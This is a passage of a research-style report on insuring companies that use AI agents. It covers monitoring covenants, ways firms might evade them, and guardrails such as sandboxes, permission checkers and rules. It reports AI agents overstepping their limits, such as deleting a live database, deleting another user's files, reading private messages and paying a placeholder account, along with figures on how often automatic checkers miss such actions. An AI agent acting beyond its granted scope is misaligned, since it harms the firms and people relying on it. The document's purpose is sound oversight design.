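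Volunteers were also safer drivers to begin with, so the change in behaviour explains only 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first period. An insurer of AI agents that simply compared monitored customers with the rest could overstate the benefit of monitoring by more than half.

Claims rose again after the device was removed, so an annual audit may improve review only around the time of the audit. The drivers also received the discount themselves, whereas an employed reviewer gains nothing when the company's premium falls. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have paid $93 to avoid being monitored, and reviewers may dislike it just as much.

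The programme's insurer didn't use the tracking data to handle claims, so drivers had no reason to fear that the device would be used to deny them cover after an accident. This feature is worth copying, because a company may share its review logs more willingly if they affect its premium and deductible but can't be used to refuse an honest claim.

### Four ways to require a safeguard

Suppose an insurer wants a person to approve every payment above $5,000 that an agent makes. It can write this requirement into the contract in several ways, and the consequences for a company that doesn't comply differ greatly depending on the wording and the law that governs the policy.

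| Form | Example | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on the application | "A person approves every agent payment above $5,000" | The whole policy, if the statement was false and important to the insurer |
| Condition of cover | The company promises to keep this approval in place all year | The claim, and sometimes all cover from then on |
| Exclusion | The policy doesn't pay for agent payments that nobody approved | Cover for those payments only |
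| Price discount | 10% off if the logs show that people approved these payments | The discount |

A statement on the application describes the company only on the day someone signs it, which is a weakness with AI agents because a developer can change an agent's permissions in a minute. A policy condition applies all year, but a company can break it without noticing. An exclusion matches the penalty to the fault most fairly, but it may leave a company uninsured for the accident it fears most, an agent action that bypasses approval.

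Insurers can wait until a claim arrives to check a statement, condition or exclusion. That is cheap, but by then the harm has happened. To give a discount sensibly, the insurer has to collect evidence beforehand, while there is still time to improve the review.

### What a false answer can cost

In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. The application asked about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that the chief executive and the person responsible for network security signed a statement that ICS used MFA for administrative access. The policy, worth $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith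 (2022), began on 4 April.

In May ICS suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said its investigation found that multi-factor authentication protected only the company's firewall, not its server. ICS had told Travelers that it had improved its security after an earlier ransomware attack in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password.

Travelers sued in July. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in August both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning. They agreed that it would cover nobody for any claim, past or future, so ICS lost its cover for unrelated incidents as well as for the attack. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the statement was false or whether anyone at ICS knew it was.

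A company could easily make the same kind of mistake about an agent. Its finance director might sign a form stating that a person approves every change to the live database, because that is the company's rule. But a developer may have given the agent standing permission to make such changes, as many Claude Code users have done for system commands. The threat of losing the policy can't prevent this mistake if the director believes the answer is true. Before anyone signs, an engineer should export the agent's actual permission settings, and the company should attach them to the application with the date and any exceptions.

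### Drafting a covenant for agents

A simple monitoring covenant might read, "A human approves every high-risk action." This wording would allow a reviewer to click "yes" on every request within two seconds. It would also allow a company to define "high-risk" as anything above $1 million. A standing permission granted last year might also count as approval.

A careful company can also breach the same sentence of the covenant. If PocketOS had signed this covenant, and nobody had seen a request before its agent deleted the database, the company would have breached it even if its staff had closely read every request they did see.

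A better covenant would define the actions, then require evidence that the review works. The draft below is only an illustration. A company and its insurer should base the numbers on a few months of the company's own records.

1. High-risk actions are those that delete data the company can't restore within 48 hours, pay more than $5,000 or pay a new recipient, send customer data outside the company, or change who can access a system. The company's software will hold each one until a named person has seen its full content and answered. A standing permission is not an approval.
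2. The company will record each request, what the reviewer saw, the answer and the times. It will keep the records for two years where neither the agent nor the reviewers can alter them.
3. Each quarter, a tester acceptable to the insurer will plant at least 100 errors among the high-risk requests. Reviewers will stop at least 70% of them and will refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests.
4. No reviewer will receive more than 60 high-risk requests in a working day.
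5. The company will report within three days any high-risk action that took effect without approval, and any approved action that proved harmful. The insurer will not raise the premium because of an incident that the company reported on time and that led to no claim.

The limit of 60 requests leaves eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day, slightly more than the model's recommended 6.4 minutes. At 300 requests a day, a reviewer would have 1.6 minutes for each and, in the model, would miss 45% of harmful actions, raising expected harm from $2 to about $22 an action. A workload limit is useful because simple arithmetic is enough to check it, although a reviewer with plenty of time may still not read the requests.

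The required catch rate is the strongest of these duties, because reviewers can't meet it just by clicking. It also leaves room for better methods. If an automatic checker catches more errors than people do, the two sides can agree to test the checker and the reviewers together and relax the rule that a person must see everything. Planted errors should also keep reviewers more alert, which is useful in a covenant even though it is a problem in an experiment.

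A company can still pass or fail the catch-rate test by luck. Suppose ten reviewers see ten planted errors each, and each reviewer's results are as similar to one another as in the earlier example. A company whose true catch rate is 80% would fail by scoring below 70% in about 3% of quarters, which means at least one failure in roughly one year in ten. A company whose true rate is 60% would pass about 8% of the time. With only 20 planted errors in total, the 80% company would fail 9% of the time and the 60% company would pass 25% of the time.

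For this reason, a company should not lose its cover over one poor score. The insurer could repeat the test and, if the score is still low, raise the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000 until the score improves. The company then bears more of the risk when the evidence of its care is weaker, as Holmstrom's analysis recommends. The insurer should cancel the whole policy only for deliberate lies.

### How companies could evade each duty

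Each duty leaves a way out for a company that wants to keep the lower premium without doing the work.

| Duty | How a company could evade it | How the insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-risk actions | Split a $20,000 payment into five, or label deletions as routine | Sample the actions labelled low-risk and add up payments to the same recipient |
| Logs | Let the agent act through an account that isn't logged | Match the log against the bank's and cloud host's own records |
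| Catch rate | Warn reviewers about the test, or put the best reviewers on duty | Choose the errors and the dates, and spread them over the quarter |
| Workload limit | Put requests under the names of people who don't review | Compare names and times in the log with staff rotas |
| Incident reports | Treat a harmful action as an ordinary technical fault | Look for unexplained refunds, restored backups and customer complaints |

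Matching records from two independent sources is probably the most useful check for the money. If PocketOS had been insured on these terms, the insurer could have compared the company's approvals with its cloud host's list of deletions and found any deletion without a matching approval. Running this comparison every night would catch small unauthorised actions before a large one happened. The comparison can't show whether a reviewer read a request, so the insurer also needs to test reviewers with planted errors.

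Companies may also fail to report incidents because their lawyers advise against it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use it in court. An agent covenant should therefore list the information that the company must hand over even if its lawyers object, such as the command, the approval record and the agent's permissions at the time.

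### Whether insurers make good regulators

Covenants like this one give insurers some of the functions of a safety regulator, and legal scholars disagree about how well insurers perform them. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes do better than government because they are better placed to collect the information that safety rules depend on. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators aren't paid for performance, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk.

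Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the leading sceptics. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. A more basic objection is that insurers' safety work often only repairs the damage insurance has done to people's incentives.

Cyber insurance is the sceptics' most relevant case. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to reduce policyholders' risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up a safeguard, the same problem that Travelers alleged at ICS. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers did not anticipate the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Schwarcz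 and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, with difficult risks that include agents transferring money incorrectly or placing unwanted orders.

Some of these problems are smaller for a company that reviews an agent's actions than for the AI developers at the centre of this debate. Approval software records every decision automatically, and an insurer can get evidence from planted errors without waiting for losses. The commercial pressure that Schwarcz and Wolff describe is harder to escape. Brokers and clients want quick, undemanding assessments, so an insurer that requires 100 planted errors a quarter may lose customers to one that asks only for a signature.

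In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud providers, and agree on some required controls, including multi-factor authentication. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without its funding. The reply is fair but limited, because a scan that finds an unprotected server can't show whether a reviewer reads a request before approving it.

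Trout also predicts that insurance will reduce harm overall when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard the cover creates. There is most room for this where people took too little care before they had insurance. The standard example is a firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

The firm in the earlier example has $100,000 of assets and an agent with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm. The results below apply if the firm has either no insurance or full cover at a fair price.

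| Firm's position | Review time | Expected harm per action | Firm's own cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.8 minutes | $20 | $3.83 |
| Full cover, review not checked | None | $50 | $50.00 |
| Full cover, 6.4 minutes of review verified | 6.4 minutes | $2 | $8.44 |

Insurance with a verified covenant cuts the harm by nine tenths, and the same insurance without verification more than doubles it. But the firm pays more than twice as much with the verified policy as with none, because strangers currently bear most of the harm. The firm will probably buy the policy only if it is very afraid of bankruptcy, or if a customer or the law requires the policy. A customer that demands proof of insurance from a small supplier should therefore ask what the insurer checks.

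The sceptics have the better case when the company can pay for its own mistakes. In the model, such a company already reviews for 6.4 minutes without insurance, so the best covenant can only restore the care that insurance would otherwise remove. Trout's own framework also predicts little benefit for small risks. Real companies may misjudge their risks, though, and an insurer with test results from hundreds of customers could tell them which errors reviewers usually miss. That would improve on having no insurance, but only if insurers collect and share such results.

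### The market in 2026

Most insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover rather than by setting duties like these. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American market up to August 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January. In July the Insurance Services Office, which writes those standard forms, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

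Some exclusions are extremely broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It could apply even if the AI did nothing wrong or, read literally, if nobody used AI. Other insurers have obtained permission to use an exclusion but have not applied it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own.

An exclusion removes moral hazard by leaving the company to bear the whole loss, but only if the company's managers know about the exclusion. Other companies may have cover for their agents without knowing it. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that neither mention agents nor charge for covering them.

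A few insurers have rewritten existing policies to include AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy, launched in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover many companies that buy their agents from a vendor. Cyber policies also differ in how they define a "user". According to CSIS, a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

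Several specialist insurers, including Armilla, offer cover written for AI. AIUC's limits go up to $50 million, twice Armilla's. Several startups also offer AI vendors warranties, safety certificates and proof of insurance, which Trout describes as a way to earn customers' trust. A certificate can be good evidence about a vendor's agent, but it is poor evidence about the customer's reviewers, and it can go out of date when the agent is updated.

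Insurers still know little about how their customers supervise AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, participants reported that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting". Beazley now asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, which is an improvement, but it still relies on customers to describe their own practices accurately. These accounts don't mention any insurer that tests reviewers with planted errors.

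Munich Re comes closest to monitoring an AI system directly. For its aiSure policies, it agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. This measures the AI rather than the people who review its work, but it could still preserve the company's incentive to review carefully. If the payment depends only on the AI's measured error rate, a company that catches the errors receives the same payment as one that lets them through, and also avoids the losses. It therefore has as much reason to review carefully as a company with no insurance. However, the payment may not match the loss. A system that meets its target all year can still make one ruinous mistake, and the policy might pay nothing for it.

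## Choosing guardrails that keep the review still needed

An insurer can require a company to review an agent's high-risk actions, but someone still has to decide which actions a person needs to see. Guardrails can reduce the number of actions that need review, and they differ in what they leave to the reviewer.

| Guardrail | Review it can safely replace | Review it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
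| Sandbox that limits damage | Approval of actions that stay inside it and that the company can undo | Approval of anything that reaches outside it, and checks that the work inside is correct |
| Automatic checker that blocks | The search for plainly dangerous commands | Judgement about actions that are wrong for reasons nobody wrote down |
| Warning that leaves the decision to a person | None | Every decision, including those without a warning |
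| Rules written in advance | Decisions that a rule settles with a yes or a no | Requests that a rule sends back to a person, and cases its author didn't foresee |

### Sandboxes and the case for fewer prompts

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in its working folder and contact only approved internet addresses. The agent works without asking inside those limits, and the user gets a prompt when it tries to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both limits. An agent could send private files to a stranger if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

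Sandboxing deliberately reduces review, and Anthropic argues that this makes people safer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. A sandbox that removes unimportant prompts should leave people more attention for the important ones. Anthropic prefers a fixed boundary for office workers who can't read system commands, because they gain little from being asked to approve them.

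A reviewer who gets 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 1.6 minutes for each. If a sandbox cuts the requests by 84%, as it did in Anthropic's own use, 48 remain, and the reviewer has ten minutes for each. If 3 of the original 300 are harmful and all 3 reach outside the sandbox, they are still among the 48, so the harmful share rises from 1% to about 6%. This matters because people miss less of what they are looking for when it is more common.

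However, the 84% figure measures the number of prompts, not whether people caught more of the bad requests among those that remained. Yan's experiment gives a little evidence that they might not. People whose automatic reviewer handled routine actions saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% among people who reviewed every action themselves. The experiment is a poor test of Anthropic's argument, though, because 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

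The argument also depends on people knowing what the guardrail restricts. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts system commands but not the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services. A reviewer who has heard that the agent is "in a sandbox" might approve, with little scrutiny, an email or payment that the sandbox doesn't restrict. Most of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they grant permission more readily in a controlled environment, so a vague description of the sandbox's limits could lead people to approve harmful actions.

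### How often automatic checkers err

Anthropic's study of paid testers found that automatic checkers are good at detecting obviously dangerous commands. They do worse when an agent goes further than the user meant while carrying out a task. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of Claude Code's checker missed 17% of 52 such actions from real use and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

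In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and the best guardrail agreed with them 79.9% of the time. It was right only about half the time on actions from tasks that contained a trap. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube from the browser history, and the easy shortcut deletes the history for every site.

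The researchers then had an agent carry out 45 tasks with traps. It finished them all but broke a safety condition in 17. The best guardrail reduced that number to 15 by correcting one unsafe run and stopping another, but it also stopped a safe run.

A company that read only the headline score could easily take 79.9% accuracy to mean that this guardrail stops 80% of harmful actions, when it stops 2 in 17, or 12%. In the earlier model, that company would cut its review from 6.4 to 3.2 minutes, and expected harm would rise from $2 to about $8.80 an action, so it would be safer with no guardrail. The 12% is a rough figure from a small set of deliberately difficult tasks, but a company could easily mistake accuracy for the share of harmful actions stopped with any product.

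The models in that study are now about a year old. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a similar weakness in current products when they gave coding agents deliberately ambiguous requests. In one case, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and it tries to delete someone else's. The checker in Claude Code approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, compared with 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% for OpenAI's Codex.

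In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule it broke. More capable models didn't reliably do better, presumably because they couldn't know the rule either. A colleague who knows who owns the files might catch the mistake at once, so a company should give up this kind of review last.

### Warnings and the checks they may displace

Warnings leave every decision to the reviewer, so in principle they don't replace any review, but people may treat the absence of a warning as approval.

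The *Safety Nudges* study followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. A browser extension used a second AI model to check each answer for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. The extension hid the results in the first week and displayed them in the second. Of the 45 users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Users challenged or corrected the chatbot after 6.2% of flagged answers when the flags were visible, compared with 2.4% when they were hidden. But they asked for sources less often, and their overall scrutiny of flagged answers didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

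While the warnings were on, users also reported practicing all five of the survey's checking habits less often, including verifying important information elsewhere and comparing answers from different chatbots. Only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant, from about 3.6 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. One user said that without the tool, "I sometimes don't think to check."

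That looks like risk compensation, but the study had no control group, and everyone had the week without warnings first. People may have asked the chatbot about different things in the second week. In a follow-up two to three weeks later, 26 of the 45 participants said they checked answers more than they had before the study, which suggests that any relaxation didn't last after the warnings stopped.

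The "No issues detected" message is the part most worth changing. Some users took it as confirmation that an answer was correct, and one said it "makes me trust the information more". But in a test on 100 conversations, the tool agreed with the researchers about whether there was any problem only 75% of the time. For agents, a company could show only warnings, or state what the tool did and didn't check, such as "Amount matches the invoice. Bank details not checked."

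### Rules that settle a decision and rules that postpone it

Yan's experiment suggests that a rule gives people little protection if it leaves the decision open. In the experiment, 113 people supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Thirty-five of them began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The others either approved each of the 18 actions themselves or had an automatic reviewer.

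People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. It is also weak evidence on whether machines judge better than people, because the automatic reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions.

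The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, they approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked those actions without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". When the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action.

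The rules may have given people a false sense of protection. Having dealt with the dangers in advance, they may have assumed that whatever still reached them was fairly safe. Another possibility is that the rules changed what people thought they had agreed to. Someone who picks "ask" over "never" for spending has accepted that some spending is fine, and may see a $25 airport lounge pass as the sort of thing they had in mind, even if they feel no safer.

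The design can't separate these explanations, because the groups differed in when they made decisions, how many prompts they saw and which actions triggered a prompt. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since the rule-writers saw about 11 prompts each, fewer than the people who approved everything. The gap also can't be just because stricter people chose "never" and so dropped out of the later prompts, since the 20-point figure counts all the overreach, including what the "never" rules blocked.

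The questionnaire results don't support the idea that writing rules gave people a false sense of protection. People who wrote rules didn't report reliably more control than the others, although the questionnaire didn't measure how safe they felt. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same prompts and have only half the participants write rules first.

Rules can work much better when they make clear which actions are allowed and a machine applies them. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each ambiguous request stating its limits, such as that the agent could delete only files in the test environment that belonged to a named user and project. On the same actions as before, Claude Code's checker now missed 8% of the out-of-scope ones, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's 20% to 26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these limits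 in place, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

The researchers took those sentences from the test's answer key, so the limits were complete. A company that writes its own limits will leave some out. Writing them should still be worth the few minutes it takes, because a stated limit helps the agent, the checker and the person who reviews whatever is left.

Broad categories are harder to enforce than lists of named people, folders or accounts. Yan also tested an AI model that sorted software tools by what they could do, such as spend or delete. A "never" rule that relied on the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

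### Making reviewers think before they approve

Some review will remain whichever guardrails a company chooses. Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep it careful, including deliberate friction, which makes the reviewer think before approving. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence for the proposals varies a great deal.

| Remedy | How it might work for an agent | Evidence |
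|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The reviewer enters the amount due before seeing the agent's figure | Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of friction with AI advice in 2021, and it reduced over-reliance |
| Clearer displays | The screen lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people worked faster but no more accurately |
| Planted errors | Missing several triggers a break or retraining | Airports have long used them to measure performance |
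| Breaks | The software limits the length of a session | Laboratory research on sustained attention |
| Rotation | Reviewers alternate between supervising the agent and doing the task themselves | Research on boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles |
| Separate roles | The person who wants the action done doesn't approve it | An argument about incentives |
| Tracking questions | The company checks whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | None yet, as this is a new proposal |

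Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than approving an agent's actions, so a company should test a remedy before relying on it. Friction also has a drawback that the other remedies don't. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. If a question appeared before every approval, people would soon click through it. Friction makes most sense for the few requests where a mistake would be expensive.

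Rotation also helps because people who regularly do the task by hand should stay good enough at it to spot the agent's mistakes. Monitoring reviewers has another drawback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge individuals.

### One agent with files, email and payments

Suppose the office manager at a small wholesaler supervises an agent that makes 200 file changes, sends 40 emails and makes 10 supplier payments on a normal day. If every action needed 6.4 minutes of review, as in the earlier model, the manager would need almost 27 hours to review one day's work.

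There are precedents for treating actions differently according to their risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and recycle bins wherever the task allows them, logs and later checks for low-risk steps, and explicit approval for high-impact ones. The wholesaler might start with these settings.

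| | Runs without approval | Needs the manager's approval | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Edits in one working folder that keeps old versions | Changes to the price list | Deletion, and all access to payroll |
| Email | Replies without attachments to people already in the conversation | New recipients, attachments and any promise of money | Mailings to more than 20 people |
| Payments | Invoices up to $500 from listed suppliers, to a total of $2,000 a day | Larger invoices from listed suppliers | Adding a supplier or changing bank details |

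A sandbox can replace almost all approvals for work on files, because the manager can look through the changes the next morning and restore an old version. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. That setting alone isn't enough, since the agent can also ruin a file by overwriting it. The manager's firm gives the agent no access to payroll because the agent can send email, so anything it can read could leave the company.

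Nobody can recall an email once it has arrived. Yan suggests a short countdown for some actions, and the firm could hold routine replies for ten minutes while an automatic checker compares them with the firm's written limits. The manager could then cancel any reply the checker flags. The firm shouldn't count the delay as human review unless someone also reads the unflagged replies.

Fixed rules work best for payments, because software can check for an exact match between a bank account and a list. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that flagged recipients who weren't on an approved list. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms, the cause was that the user had named the recipient only in an ordinary message, which the system didn't use. In one of those runs, the flag also exposed a real mistake, when the agent sent money to a placeholder account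 called "UNKNOWN_IBAN". The wholesaler should therefore keep its supplier list up to date, and someone other than the manager should phone a supplier before changing its bank details.

If one file change, nine emails and three payments a day still need approval, the manager has 13 requests to read, which take about 83 minutes at 6.4 minutes each. The screen should show the full message or the real account details without a green tick, because Hedlund's first condition implies that people can relax only in response to protection they notice. For the three payments, the manager can enter the amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure.

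The daily limit caps what the agent can lose on payments that nobody approves only if someone compares those payments with the bank's records. A check every morning would keep the loss to about $2,000 on a weekday. If the firm waited for the monthly statement, the loss could reach $40,000 over 20 working days.

The firm should also plant an error in about one request in 20, which gives it ten results in roughly three weeks. Ten results are too few to judge the manager, but several months of results may reveal a pattern. If the manager stops nearly all the wrong payments but often approves the wrong attachment, the firm should block the agent from attaching files until the firm has a better way to check them.
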